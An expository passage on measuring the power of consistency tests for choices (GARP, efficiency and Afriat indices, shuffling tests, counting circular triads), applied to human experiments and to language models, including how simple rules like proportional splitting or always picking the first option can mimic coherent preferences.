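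The table compares these examples with the altruism experiment and with a second experiment that Andreoni and colleagues analyzed, in which people traded off the size of a prize against the chance of winning it. The random choosers are equally likely to pick any point on a budget line.

| Share of choosers who fail | GARP, no waste allowed | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-budget example, random choosers | 11% | 9% | 7% |
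| Prices of $99/$101 and $100/$100, random choosers | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Altruism experiment, random choosers | 75% | 59% | 46% |
| Altruism experiment, participants | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| Risk experiment, random choosers | 91% | 80% | 68% |
| Risk experiment, participants | 44% | 14% | 7% |

Sippel found a much steeper fall in power. He ran 1,000 simulations on each of three data sets, two experimental and one national. Almost 90% of random choosers passed at an efficiency threshold of 0.95, and more than 97% passed at 0.90. Some studies had cited high efficiency as strong support for utility maximization, but Sippel argued that at 90% efficiency the theory's implications no longer distinguish it from random behavior. He advised against ever using the index to excuse violations.

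That advice looks too strong given the table, where three of the four sets of budgets keep most of their power at 0.95. Part of the gap arises because Sippel's random choosers clustered around equal spending, and choosers of that kind fail only 40% of the time at 0.95 on the altruism budgets. The number of goods probably matters too. Sippel's experiment had eight, and random spending over eight goods tends to produce similar bundles, which rarely conflict by much. The only way to know how much power is lost at a 0.95 threshold is to simulate it on the actual budgets.

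An average index should also be compared with the average for random choosers. Random choosers average 0.88 on the altruism budgets and 0.82 on the risk budgets. On the two-budget example they average 0.98, a nearly perfect score, because eight in nine of them happen to choose consistently.

### Subtracting the passes that random choice would produce

The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a score in 1991 that combines the pass rate with the difficulty of the test. Timothy Beatty and Ian Crawford applied it to revealed preference in 2011:

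predictive success = pass rate − share of possible outcomes that would pass

If all points on a budget line count equally, the second term is 1 minus the Bronars power. The score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means real choosers pass as often as random ones. The two-budget test is so weak that even if everyone passes, the score is only 1 − 8/9 = 0.11.

Researchers can also use the score to compare theories of different strictness on the same data, since fewer datasets pass a stricter theory's test, but the theory also allows fewer outcomes. *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty* (Polisson, Quah and Renou, 2017) compares models of risky choice, such as expected utility, and lists predictive success among its tools.

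The threshold can change which experiment scores higher. With no waste allowed, the altruism experiment scores 0.91 − 0.25 = 0.66 and the risk experiment 0.56 − 0.09 = 0.47. At a threshold of 0.95, the altruism score falls to 0.57 and the risk score rises to 0.66. Participants in the risk experiment made many small errors, which are allowed at the lower threshold, while most random choosers still fail the test on its budgets.

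Predictive success is also a poor guide to how strongly a pass by one chooser supports coherence. Suppose all participants pass one test, which half of random choosers would also pass, and half of participants pass a second test, which almost no random chooser would pass. Both tests have a predictive success of about 0.5. Passing the first only doubles the odds that the chooser is coherent rather than random, while passing the second nearly rules out random choice.

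### How close a passing chooser came to failing

Bronars power is the same whatever the participants do. Andreoni and colleagues wanted measures that take account of their choices, and turned the efficiency index around. Instead of shrinking budgets until violations disappear, their Afriat power index expands them until one appears. The index is the smallest g, at least 1, for which counting xₜ as directly revealed preferred to xₛ whenever

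g × pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·xₛ

would create a violation. Suppose one chooser in the two-budget example buys (2.2, 1.9) and then (1.9, 2.2), and another buys (3, 1.5) and then (1.5, 3). Both pass. Each of the first chooser's bundles costs $6.30 at the other budget's prices, so g = 6.3/6 = 1.05. The second chooser's bundles would cost $7.50, so g = 1.25. A small change could have made the first chooser fail, while the second was never close.

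Andreoni and colleagues suggest applying the same tolerance to violations and passes. If researchers forgive violations down to 0.95, they should count a passed test as demanding only if g is at most 1.05. By that rule, 82% of participants in the altruism experiment passed a demanding test, 2% failed seriously, and 16% faced a test that wasn't demanding enough to tell. In the risk experiment, the figures were 75%, 15% and 10%.

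Andreoni and colleagues recommend starting with the Afriat confidence index, which is the Afriat power index multiplied by the efficiency index. It is easy to calculate and gives every participant a score, below 1 for serious violations and above 1 for undemanding tests. But neither the confidence index nor the power index is a probability, so neither can replace power in a likelihood ratio. The power index also depends on the most favorable comparison, so a person gets a good score if one pair of budgets crosses close to their choices, even if all the other budgets are useless.

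Their optimal placement index instead measures how well each budget was placed to reveal a contradiction with a choice on another. Suppose the chooser buys (1, 2.5) on the first budget. Choices on one third of the second budget line would contradict that choice. If the second budget were $4.50 instead of $6, its line would pass through (1, 2.5), and choices on five ninths of it would be contradictory. The placement index is (1/3)/(5/9) = 0.6, so the test had 60% of the power it could have had at those prices. If the chooser had bought (3, 1.5), no choice on the second budget could have contradicted it, and the index would be zero.

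Researchers can use this to see which budgets to move, but it checks only for direct contradictions between pairs of choices. It can also overstate a test's power when people choose at the corners of their budgets. In the altruism experiment, 28% of participants always kept everything. Several budgets met at that corner, so these participants scored 100%, and Andreoni and colleagues warn that such a test may be fairly easy.

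A third measure, the jittering index, is the amount of random noise that must be added to a person's choices for 5% of the noisy copies to violate GARP. Researchers compare that amount with the noise they believe the choices already contain. In the altruism experiment, over 85% of choices were in multiples of ten tokens. Andreoni and colleagues calculate that this rounding alone made the test powerful enough for at least 38% of participants. If other sources added as much noise again, the figure would be about 95%. The result therefore depends heavily on how much noise researchers assume, which can't be determined from the data.

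### When only part of the spending is random

Few people would spend all their money at random, so Hjertstrand lets the random part vary. His simulated chooser spends

(1 − λ) × observed share + λ × random share

on each good, where λ is the fraction of the budget spent at random. At λ = 1 this is the Bronars chooser, and at λ = 0 it is the real one. Simulating many values in between gives a power curve, which shows how much randomness a test needs before it notices.

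The two-budget example shows why these curves often start flat. A chooser who splits the non-random part of each budget equally between the goods violates GARP only if spending on good 1 falls below one third of the first budget and spending on good 2 falls below one third of the second. If λ, the random share of the budget, is less than one third, neither can happen and power is zero. Power rises to 2.8% at λ = 0.5 and 11.1% at λ = 1.

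Hjertstrand applied the method to the participants who satisfied GARP in the altruism experiment and to a smaller group who had faced eleven budgets. He also used a similar experiment by Raymond Fisman, Shachar Kariv and Daniel Markovits in which 76 people each faced fifty budgets. Most of them violated GARP, so he first shrank each person's budgets by that person's efficiency index.

| Fraction of spending that is random | Average power, 8 budgets | Average power, 11 budgets | Average power, 50 budgets (shrunk) |
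|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 7% | 41% |
| 50% | 28% | 39% | 80% |
| 70% | 47% | 72% | 91% |
| 100% | 74% | 94% | 99% |

A test with eleven budgets detects purely random choice very well, but a chooser who spends half the money at random would still pass more often than not. Power also varies widely between participants, which an average doesn't show. With eight budgets and 10% random spending, power was zero for at least half the participants and 55% for the participant with the highest power.

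As λ rises, the method biases the simulated choices toward equal spending on every good, even if the real person never spends that way. Hjertstrand's second version centers the random part on the observed shares instead. With eight budgets, this reduces average power at λ = 1 from 74% to 37%. With eleven budgets, the test has zero power for at least half the participants, even at λ = 1.

This is partly because, when a person spends nothing on a good, the second version's random draws also give that good a share of zero. If someone always keeps all the tokens, every simulated choice is therefore identical to the real one, so the power is zero. Neither version includes a rule for deciding which λ to take seriously, and Hjertstrand leaves that to the reader.

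### Different budgets make different tests

Some researchers draw new budgets at random for each participant. This covers more prices, but participants then take tests of different power. At the prices in the two-budget example, someone who draws incomes of $6 and $6 takes a test with 11% power. Incomes of $6 and $9 give 7% power, and $6 and $12 give none, so passing that last test is no evidence of coherent preferences.

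These differences shrink with many budgets but may not vanish. In Hjertstrand's fifty-budget data, power against fully random spending was close to 100% for at least three quarters of the participants but only 44% for one. At least part of this spread comes from shrinking each person's budgets by their own efficiency index. The least consistent people's budgets shrink the most, so they get the easiest test, and they pass it by construction. Researchers can avoid this by fixing one threshold in advance and simulating random choosers on each participant's own budgets at that threshold.

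## Choosing the rival behaviour the test must rule out

How strong a test looks can depend on the choice of rival behaviour. In one study of a language model, 99.9% of choosers who spent at random failed the same kind of test that only 8% of choosers assembled from the model's own answers failed. Reporting only the first figure would make the test look decisive.

### GPT-3.5 and 25 budgets

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* describes a 2023 test of GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Economists asked the model 25 times in a row to divide 100 points between two goods. Each point bought between 0.1 and 1 unit of a good, and these rates changed at random from round to round. In one domain, the goods were two assets, only one of which would pay out, with equal chances. In the other three, they were money today or in a month, money for the model or for a stranger,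 and meat or tomatoes. The economists ran each 25-round set 100 times per domain and gave the same tasks to a sample of Americans.

The model scored almost perfectly. Its efficiency index averaged at least 0.997 in every domain, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for people.

Besides uniform random spending, the researchers tried a second rival. They built 10,000 simulated choosers by drawing 25 choices at random from those the model had actually made, and did the same with people's choices. The share of these recombined choosers who violate GARP is the bootstrap power. For people's choices it was between 95.4% and 99.8%. For the model's it was 7.9% for risk, 26.3% for time, 26.0% for giving and 8.5% for food. (The appendix prints "time" twice in this list, but the second must be food, the only domain left.)

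The table turns these figures into pass rates and sets them beside those of the real choosers.

| Domain | GPT-3.5 runs that passed | Recombined GPT-3.5 choices that passed | People who passed | Recombined human choices that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 95% | 92.1% | 60.9% | 4.6% |
| Time | 89% | 73.7% | 79.1% | 3.4% |
| Giving | 81% | 74.0% | 52.2% | 0.2% |
| Food | 92% | 91.5% | 43.5% | 0.2% |

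People passed far more often than mixtures of different people's choices, so each person was consistent in a way the group wasn't. GPT-3.5's runs passed only slightly more often than mixtures of choices from its runs, and in the food domain the difference was half a percentage point. A pass favours an error-free chooser over uniform random spending by a likelihood ratio of 1,000, but over recombined GPT-3.5 choices by a ratio of only 1.09 to 1.36.

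### One formula for four kinds of goods

The researchers say the bootstrap power is low because the method relies on choosers having different preferences. If every run has the same preferences, mixing the runs changes nothing and the mixtures pass too. They conclude that the budgets were demanding enough.

Their estimates support the first part of this. They fitted a utility function to each run and each person, with one parameter for how readily the chooser shifts spending toward the cheaper good. The standard deviation of that parameter was 0.02 to 0.07 across the model's runs and 0.3 to 4.4 across people. The high failure rates for recombined human choices also suggest that the budgets weren't the problem.

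Runs that follow the same arithmetic rule would look just as similar to each other as runs with the same preferences. The simplest such rule is to put 50 points on each good every time. On any budget, this even split gives the largest possible product of the two quantities. The resulting choices therefore match those of someone who ranks bundles by that product, and they satisfy GARP whatever the prices and however many budgets researchers use.

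GPT-3.5 didn't split its points evenly, but the estimates point to a rule that is nearly as simple. In the fitted model, the share of points that goes to good A is

g / ((p_A/p_B)^r + g), with r = ρ/(1 − ρ) and g = (α/(1 − α))^(1/(1 − ρ))

where p_A and p_B are the prices, α is the weight on good A (in the risk domain, on the better outcome) and ρ is the parameter for shifting toward the cheaper good. Across the four domains, the pooled estimates for GPT-3.5 put α between 0.501 and 0.512 and ρ between 0.466 and 0.520. If both are exactly 0.5, then r and g both equal 1. Since a good's price is one divided by its return, the formula becomes

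share for A = return on A / (return on A + return on B)

If A returns 0.8 per point and B returns 0.2, splitting 100 points in proportion to returns gives A 80 points and B 20. In practice questions with these returns, the model's sample answers included splits of 75/25, 80/20 and 70/30. The proportional rule maximizes a utility function, the sum of the square roots of the two quantities, so a chooser who follows it exactly can never violate GARP.

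The similarity across domains is harder to explain by taste. People weighted their own money at 0.735 against a stranger's, but today's money at only 0.513 against next month's. GPT-3.5's numbers were almost the same across strangers, delays, gambles and tomatoes. They barely changed when the researchers told it to answer as a young child, an elderly person or someone with a college education. A rule that divides points according to the quoted returns would produce this pattern even if the model had no preferences about the goods.

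In a further condition, the researchers quoted the same returns the other way round. Instead of "1 point returns 0.8 dollars", the model read that 1.25 points returned 1 dollar. A chooser who cares about the payoffs should make the same choices, but the model's average index fell to 0.901 for risk, 0.884 for time, 0.698 for giving and 0.894 for food. Pooled over domains, the drop was about 0.15 for the model and 0.03 for people. The model's near-perfect scores therefore depended on how the researchers wrote the prices. It may have had stable preferences and got the division wrong, although it answered comprehension questions in this format correctly.

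The researchers suggest that in the unfamiliar format the model fell back on even splits, which are often mentioned in its training text. That can't be the whole explanation, because splitting exactly evenly in every round would have scored 1.

### Making random choice the null hypothesis

Uniform spending is only one kind of random choice, and a real chooser might be random in some other way. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, avoid having to pick one. Their null hypothesis is that the chooser draws the proportions of the goods from some distribution, which can have any shape, without regard to the budget. If so, any proportions the chooser picked were equally likely to land on any of the budgets. The test follows from that:

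1. Calculate the efficiency index of the actual choices.
2. Keep the budgets fixed and shuffle the chosen proportions among them, adjusting the quantities so that each bundle uses up its new budget.
3. Calculate the index again for every possible shuffle, or for a large random sample of them.
4. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose index is at least as high as the actual one. Reject random choice if it is small.

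Suppose a chooser splits $6 evenly between two goods, first at prices (1, 2) and then at (2, 1). The chooser buys (3, 1.5) and then (1.5, 3), which satisfies GARP. Swapping the proportions of the two bundles while still spending $6 on each gives (1.2, 2.4) and (2.4, 1.2). Each of these bundles costs only $4.80 at the other budget's prices, so the index falls to 0.8. Only the original arrangement, one of the two possible, matches the original score, so the p-value is 1/2. T choices have T! arrangements, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/T!. Researchers therefore need at least four choices to reject random choice at the 5% level.

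More choices are needed in practice. In simulations with two goods and choosers whose index was at least 0.99, the test rejected random choice at the 5% level 22% of the time with eight choices, 63% with ten and almost always with fourteen. With four goods and eight choices, it did so 61% of the time.

Cherchye and colleagues also applied the test to the fifty-budget giving experiment that Hjertstrand used, and rejected random choice at the 5% level for 82% of participants. They rejected it for only 30% of 494 supermarket shoppers, even though the shoppers' average index was 0.95, the threshold Varian suggested for near-consistency. So a high index may be no better than the same purchases would get in a random order.

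Rejecting random choice shows that the chooser's proportions depend on the budget in a way that keeps contradictions small, but not that preferences produced the dependence. An even splitter who faces enough budgets will be classed as a near-maximizer, and so will a chooser who follows the GPT-3.5 formula. The test can also miss choosers whose preferences are perfectly coherent. If someone always buys two units of cereal for each unit of milk, shuffling the identical proportions changes nothing, so the p-value is always 1. Cherchye and colleagues exclude such choosers by assumption.

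Satisfying GARP also does not show that the chooser reasons. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* finds that the worm picks its food as if it were maximizing utility, and explicitly distinguishes this from reasoning.

### Moral choices of 39 language models

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, adapted the shuffling test to moral questions. He asked 39 models how far they agreed, from 0 to 5, with five statements, including that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings and to use personal data without consent for the benefit of society. After one round of free answers, each model completed 160 rounds of choosing from 100 ready-made sets of five answers. A budget-like constraint limited the sets, so moving one answer in a given direction meant giving up movement in others.

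Seror compared each model's efficiency index with those of 1,000 simulated choosers who picked uniformly at random from the same lists, rather than shuffling the model's own choices. Two models scored higher than 99% of the random choosers, another five scored higher than 95%, and another two scored higher than 90%.

Seven of 39 models therefore passed at the 5% level, whereas about two would have passed if all of them had chosen at random. If the models' results were independent, random choice would produce seven or more passes only about 0.3% of the time, so some of the models were probably not choosing at random. But about two of the seven passes could still be luck, and the test can't show which. Seror also notes that every provider had at least one model that passed. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a provider with eight randomly choosing models would have a 34% chance of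 at least one pass.

Some of the 32 models that didn't pass at this level may not have been choosing at random. Each list held only a sample of the answers that satisfied the constraint, so a coherent model's preferred answer might have been missing. Other models clearly had no stable preferences, including one that described its answer as "just a random selection as I don't have personal preferences".

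The seven passes rule out uniform random choice, subject to the reservation about luck, but a simple rule could explain them as well as moral preferences could. Seror estimates that these models' ideal answers lay between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the midpoint of 2.5. A rule that picks the set of answers nearest the middle of the scale would probably pass too, because it maximizes closeness to a fixed point. Seror accepts that his method can't identify the source of the consistency, which might be surface mimicry of moral discourse.

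### Always choosing the first option

Several of Seror's models chose "Option 1" in every constrained round. He treats this as random choice, which is justified because Option 1 was a different, randomly drawn set of answers each time.

A model that always picks the first option will look perfectly coherent if researchers always show first whichever outcome is higher on a master list. Its choices will reproduce that list as its ranking, however many pairs they ask about. If researchers instead randomise the order within each pair, the model's choices between outcomes will be random, and 25% of closed triads will be circular.

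The 2023 study of GPT-3.5 may contain a milder case. In one condition, the model chose among 11 points on each budget line, and its average index fell to between 0.78 and 0.91. The researchers suggest that it tended to pick the first or last option. If the options were listed in order along the line, always picking the first would have meant spending everything on the same good each time, which scores 1, so the low scores would have come from switching between the two ends.

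A partial habit is harder to spot. Suppose a model has a ranking but, with probability b, ignores it and takes the first option. With random order, half of those answers agree with the ranking anyway, so each answer departs from it with probability b/2. A closed triad is then circular with probability

(b/2) × (1 − b/2)

At b = 0.2 this is 9%, the same as for a model that slips at random on one answer in ten. Counting cycles can't distinguish the two, but asking each pair in both orders can, because only the habit makes the model favor the option listed first.

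A model that always picks the first option can appear coherent even when researchers ask about each pair in both orders. It will choose each option in a pair exactly once, so every pair is tied, and code that treats ties as indifference will score the model as perfectly coherent. To catch this, researchers should report how often the two orders gave the same winner.

### Always choosing the longer text

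Suppose a model always picks the option with the longer description. If no two descriptions are equally long, its choices follow a single ranking by length, so they contain no circular triads, whatever the presentation order or number of pairs. A transitivity test therefore has zero power against this rule. The same goes for any other rule that gives each option a fixed score, such as the number of positive words in its description or how often its main noun occurs in training data.

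Researchers can give the same option more than one wording to detect a model that chooses by wording, such as one that always picks the longer text. A denser design doesn't help, because with one wording per option this model's answers really are transitive. In the simplest case, researchers write a long and a short description of A, B and C, then ask the model to choose between long A and short B, long B and short C, and long C and short A. A model that picks the longer text chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, which is a cycle. A model that ranks the outcomes themselves gives transitive answers, provided the two wordings of each option mean the same thing.

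*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) recommends the same approach for budget problems, which is to write the formal problem first, then describe it in several ways and count contradictions between the descriptions as violations. Another check is to reverse the question and ask the model which outcome it would rather avoid. A model with a ranking should name the option it rejected before, while a model that goes by length or position will name the option it chose before.

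These checks work only for features that researchers can vary without changing the outcome. If a model always picks the option that saves more lives, no rewording will separate that rule from a preference for saving lives, because the two are the same.

### A rival that is rarely inconsistent

Some incoherent rules rarely produce intransitive choices. Suppose a model compares options on three unrelated features and picks whichever is better on at least two. If A ranks first, third and second on these features, B second, first and third, and C third, second and first, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the rankings on each feature are random, such a cycle occurs in only 1 in 18 triads (5.6%).

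The table compares the four rivals on 11 separate triads, the smallest number that gives 95% power against coin flips. In the last design, each triad rotates long and short wordings as described above, without changing the three features.

| Rival | Power, one list order | Power, random order | Power, random order and rotated wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Always the first option | 0% | 96% | 96% |
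| Always the longer text | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Better on two of three features | 47% | 47% | 47% |

Getting 95% power against the last rival takes 53 separate triads, or 159 comparisons instead of 33.

### Whether richer budgets would help

Andrews notes that the GPT-3.5 study used only two goods and fairly few budgets. He expects GARP to be a more demanding test in richer settings, which are easy to create because a language model can answer far more questions than a person. He also advises keeping the model in one role within each batch, since a grocery shopper and a retirement planner shouldn't be expected to have the same preferences.

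More goods and more budgets would help detect a model that mixes several rules or applies one carelessly, but not one that follows the formula GPT-3.5 seems to have used. Dividing points in proportion to returns maximizes the sum of the square roots of the quantities for any number of goods. It therefore passes every budget test of this kind, and researchers need a different kind of question to rule it out. As Andrews notes, once choices satisfy GARP, no further test of the same data can reject utility maximization.

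One candidate is a stricter test of whether a single set of beliefs and a single utility function explain a model's choices between risky assets. Andrews found no such test on language models. If the odds never changed, the formula would pass this test too, because it divides the points in the same way as a chooser who thinks both assets are equally likely to pay out and values money by its square root. Researchers could detect the formula by changing the stated odds from round to round. A model that still put 80 points on an asset with a one-in-ten chance of paying out would be following the quoted returns and ignoring the odds.

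## Counting cycles among three options

A pass-or-fail test is too crude for a large set of pairwise choices. If a model compares all 435 pairs of 30 options, one stray answer can give it the same failing result as choosing at random. Researchers therefore often count how many closed triads are circular. The statistician Maurice Kendall and the psychologist Bernard Babington Smith published the standard method in 1940.

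### From wins to circular triads

Suppose researchers compare every pair among n options once. In a triad that isn't circular, exactly one option beats both of the others. An option with s wins does this in s(s − 1)/2 triads, one for each pair of options it beat. Adding these up over all the options counts every non-circular triad once, so the rest must be circular:

circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum of s(s − 1)/2 over all options

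For example, five options form 10 triads. If they have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins, the sum is 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7, which leaves 3 circular triads.

The count is highest when all options win about equally often. As Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, restate the method, the maximum is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. The coefficient of consistency is

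1 − circular triads / maximum

In the example the maximum is 5, so the coefficient is 0.4.

### How a coin-flipper scores

If every choice is a coin flip, each closed triad is circular with probability 1/4, so the mean number of circular triads is 1/4 of the number of closed triads, and the variance is 3/16 of that number. Overlaps between triads don't change the variance, because two triads share at most one comparison, and knowing its result doesn't change the chance that either triad is circular.

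With 30 options there are 4,060 triads, of which at most 1,120 can be circular. A coin-flipper produces 1,015 circular triads on average, with a standard deviation of 27.6. If a model produces 800, that is 7.8 standard deviations below the coin-flipper's average, so chance can't explain it. But the model is still very inconsistent, with almost 20% of its triads circular and a coefficient of only 1 − 800/1,120 = 0.29.

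The coefficient also depends on the number of options, which makes it hard to compare across studies.

| Options | Triads | Circular under coin-flipping, mean (standard deviation) | Maximum | Coefficient of an average coin-flipper | Coefficient if 5% of triads are circular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 (1.4) | 5 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 120 | 30 (4.7) | 40 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 4,060 | 1,015 (27.6) | 1,120 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
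| 100 | 161,700 | 40,425 (174) | 41,650 | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Choosing by coin flip gives an average coefficient of 0.5 on five options, but would almost never give one that high on 30. The cycle rate, which is the share of triads that are circular, is easier to interpret because coin flips give an average of 25% regardless of the number of options.

The standard deviation of 27.6 applies only to coin-flippers. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya show that the count varies more for almost any other chooser, and that the gap widens as options are added. In one of their examples, a chooser follows a ranking but gets each comparison wrong with the same probability. If that probability is 27%, the chooser also averages 800 circular triads on 30 options, but with a standard deviation of about 54, so a second run could plausibly produce anything from 690 to 910. Researchers comparing the consistency of two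 models therefore can't use the coin-flip formula for their error bars.

### Why triads are enough in a complete set

In a complete set of comparisons, every loop contains a circular triad. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. Because the set is complete, it also includes a comparison of A with C. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a circular triad, and if A beats C, then A, C and D do. Repeating this step shortens any longer loop to three options. So if there are no circular triads, some ranking fits all the answers.

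This argument depends on the comparison between A and C. If researchers asked only the four questions around the loop, the answers would still contradict every ranking, but there would be no closed triads to count. The result would be zero cycles out of zero triads, which code that doesn't handle this case might report as perfect consistency.

When the data is incomplete, researchers should search for loops of any length. They can try to build a ranking as before, removing an unbeaten option each time. If options remain but none is unbeaten, those options contain at least one loop.

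Researchers can locate the loops by dividing the graph into strongly connected components. Two options belong to the same component if a path of arrows leads from each to the other. An arrow lies on a loop exactly when it connects two options in the same component. Standard algorithms find the components in time proportional to the number of options plus the number of comparisons, so this is practical even for very large designs.

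The size of a component is a poor measure of how inconsistent the model is. If a model ranks 30 options perfectly except that it picks the worst over the best, all 30 form a single component, even though only 28 of the 4,060 triads are circular and the coefficient is 0.975. A better measure is the kind Gerasimou used, the smallest number of answers that researchers would have to discard to remove every cycle. In this example that number is one, but it is slow to calculate exactly on large graphs.

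### Estimating the cycle rate from incomplete data

Triad counts remain useful on incomplete data if there are enough closed triads. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, consider a design that includes each pair independently with probability p. A triad is closed only if all three of its pairs are included, so the expected number of closed triads is

C(n,3) × p³

where C(n,3) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 is the number of triads. Halving p halves the number of comparisons but cuts the number of closed triads by a factor of eight. This makes it expensive to spread a fixed budget over more options. The 435 comparisons that cover 30 options completely give 4,060 closed triads, but 435 random comparisons among 100 options give only about 110.

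The cycle rate among the closed triads is an unbiased estimate of the rate researchers would find if they asked about every pair. To convert it into a coefficient of consistency, Pokharel and colleagues multiply it by the total number of triads, C(n,3), divided by the maximum possible number of circular triads, and subtract the result from 1. The multiplier is 4(n − 2)/(n + 1) for odd n and 4(n − 1)/(n + 2) for even n, and it approaches 4 as n grows. If 12 of the 110 closed triads are circular, the cycle rate is 10.9%, the multiplier is 3.88 and the estimated coefficient is 0.58.

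When few triads are closed, the estimate can fall below zero, which is impossible for a true coefficient. It also assumes that pairs are chosen without regard to the answers, so it doesn't work for adaptive designs such as sorting.

### Few cycles and a stable ranking are different things

Pokharel and colleagues applied these measures to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. The models judged which of two homeless households was more vulnerable, or which of two emergency patients needed treatment first, rather than stating their own preferences. For each group of cases, the researchers first had the models compare every pair among 30 cases. They then used 325 to 698 cases and included each pair with probability 0.4. With 698 cases, that gives about 97,000 comparisons and 3.6 million closed triads.

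They ran each large design twice, with different random pairs, and fitted a ranking to each run. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives results for three of the four groups, with cycle rates calculated from the reported coefficients.

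| Cases | Model | Cycle rate | Coefficient | τ between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 561 homeless young people | Llama | 2.1% | 0.917 | 0.923 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.7% | 0.851 | 0.887 |
| | Qwen | 4.0% | 0.839 | 0.925 |
| 698 homeless families | Llama | 3.4% | 0.867 | 0.880 |
| | DeepSeek | 4.6% | 0.815 | 0.885 |
| | Qwen | 5.2% | 0.793 | 0.930 |
| 500 emergency patients | Llama | 2.5% | 0.900 | 0.895 |
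| | DeepSeek | 4.0% | 0.839 | 0.896 |
| | Qwen | 4.5% | 0.819 | 0.897 |

Llama had the fewest cycles in every group, including the fourth, which had 325 single adults. Qwen had the most stable rankings in every group, even though it had the most cycles in the three groups shown. Some differences in stability are too small to mean anything, since each τ comes from a single pair of runs and the three models almost tied on emergency patients. The gap was larger on homeless families, where Qwen's two rankings agreed on 96.5% of pairs and Llama's on 94%.

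A ranking can be stable despite many cycles because it averages over many answers. In the family design, each household takes part in about 279 comparisons, so contradictions among a few of them barely change its rank. In simulations by Pokharel and colleagues, choosers with a coefficient of 0.5 had a τ of about 0.55 with 20 options and 0.79 with 100.

A stable ranking is no evidence that a model's choices are transitive, and a low cycle rate in one run doesn't show that the model will rank the options the same way again. Two artificial choosers illustrate this. One always gives the same answers, so a complete set of questions yields the same ranking every time, even though the answers contain many cycles. The other follows a new ranking perfectly in each run, so it never produces a cycle, but its rankings differ between runs.

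These cycle rates may not carry over to other models or questions. Pokharel and colleagues revised their prompts to make the answers more consistent, which may have lowered the rates. But the models are small and old, which may have raised them. Mazeika and colleagues estimated rates below 1% for the largest models they tested, though on quite different questions.

### What happens to the cycle rate as options are added

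Pokharel and colleagues also report that the cycle rate barely changed with the number of cases. It was about the same in random subsets containing between 10% and 77.5% of the cases. In the theoretical model they use for comparison, the rate falls quickly as options are added, so they conclude that the language models' errors don't follow that model.

The theoretical model places the options at equal distances on a scale. An option d places above another wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where β says how easy neighbors are to tell apart. (This is a case of the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores.) The proof that the cycle rate falls has four steps:

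1. Let q(d) be the probability that the lower of two options d places apart wins. It is at most e^(−βd), so it shrinks rapidly with distance.
2. Take a triad whose middle option is a places below the top one and b places above the bottom one. It is circular if only the comparison between top and bottom goes the wrong way, or if only the other two do. The total probability is at most q(a + b) + q(a)q(b), which is at most 2e^(−β(a+b)).
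3. Fewer than n triads have any given pair of distances a and b. Adding up the bounds over all distances gives n times a constant, so the expected number of circular triads grows no faster than n. It also grows no slower, because there are n − 2 triads of immediate neighbors, each with the same positive chance of being circular.
4. The total number of triads grows as n³, so the cycle rate falls as 1/n².

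For example, if β = 1, the lower of two neighbors wins 27% of the time. With 30 options, about 11 of the 4,060 triads are circular, or 0.27%. With 60 options, about 23 of 34,220 are circular, or 0.07%. The percentage falls, even though the chooser is just as likely to confuse neighbors, because most of the added triads contain options that are far apart and easy to order.

The proof is sound, but the subset results don't support the contrast with the language models. In the proof, new options extend the scale. Random subsets only remove options from a fixed scale, and every triad is equally likely to end up in a subset of a given size. The expected cycle rate is therefore the same for subsets of any size, whether the answers follow the Bradley–Terry rule or any other. To test how the rate changes as the scale extends, researchers would have to add options that are better or worse than all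 the existing ones. Until then, the near-constant rate shows only that a small random subset is enough to estimate the rate for the whole set.

### Using the strength of each answer

A triad count uses only which option won each comparison. If researchers have graded answers, which say how much better one option is than the other, they can test for inconsistency in a different way. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, propose the following procedure:

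1. Average the graded answers for each pair.
2. Give each option a score, chosen so that the differences between scores match the averages as closely as possible.
3. For each pair, subtract the difference in scores from the average. What remains is the residual.
4. Square each residual, multiply it by the number of answers for that pair, and add up the results.
5. Compare the total with totals from simulated data in which scores plus random noise explain every answer. Reject the scores if the real total is unusually large.

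When the comparisons form a tree, scores can always match the averages exactly. Every residual is zero, so the test has no power, and neither does a search for cycles.

Singh and Davidov go further and say that the test can detect a departure only if the comparison graph contains an inconsistent triad. If this means a closed triad, the loop of four is a counterexample. Suppose each of its four pairs has ten graded answers, and on average A beats B by 1 point, B beats C by 1, C beats D by 1 and D beats A by 1. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so every residual is 1 and the total is 4 × 10 × 1 = 40. Answers generated from scores plus noise with a known standard deviation of 1 point would give a total above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the test easily detects the loop even though there is no closed triad. This is consistent with their first theorem, which gives the test one degree of freedom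 for each independent loop, whatever its length.

The claim holds for complete sets of comparisons. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, note that any longer loop can be written as a combination of triads. For example, the loop through A, B, C and D combines the triad A, B, C with the triad A, C, D, and the comparison between A and C cancels out. They assume a complete set and leave incomplete sets for later work.

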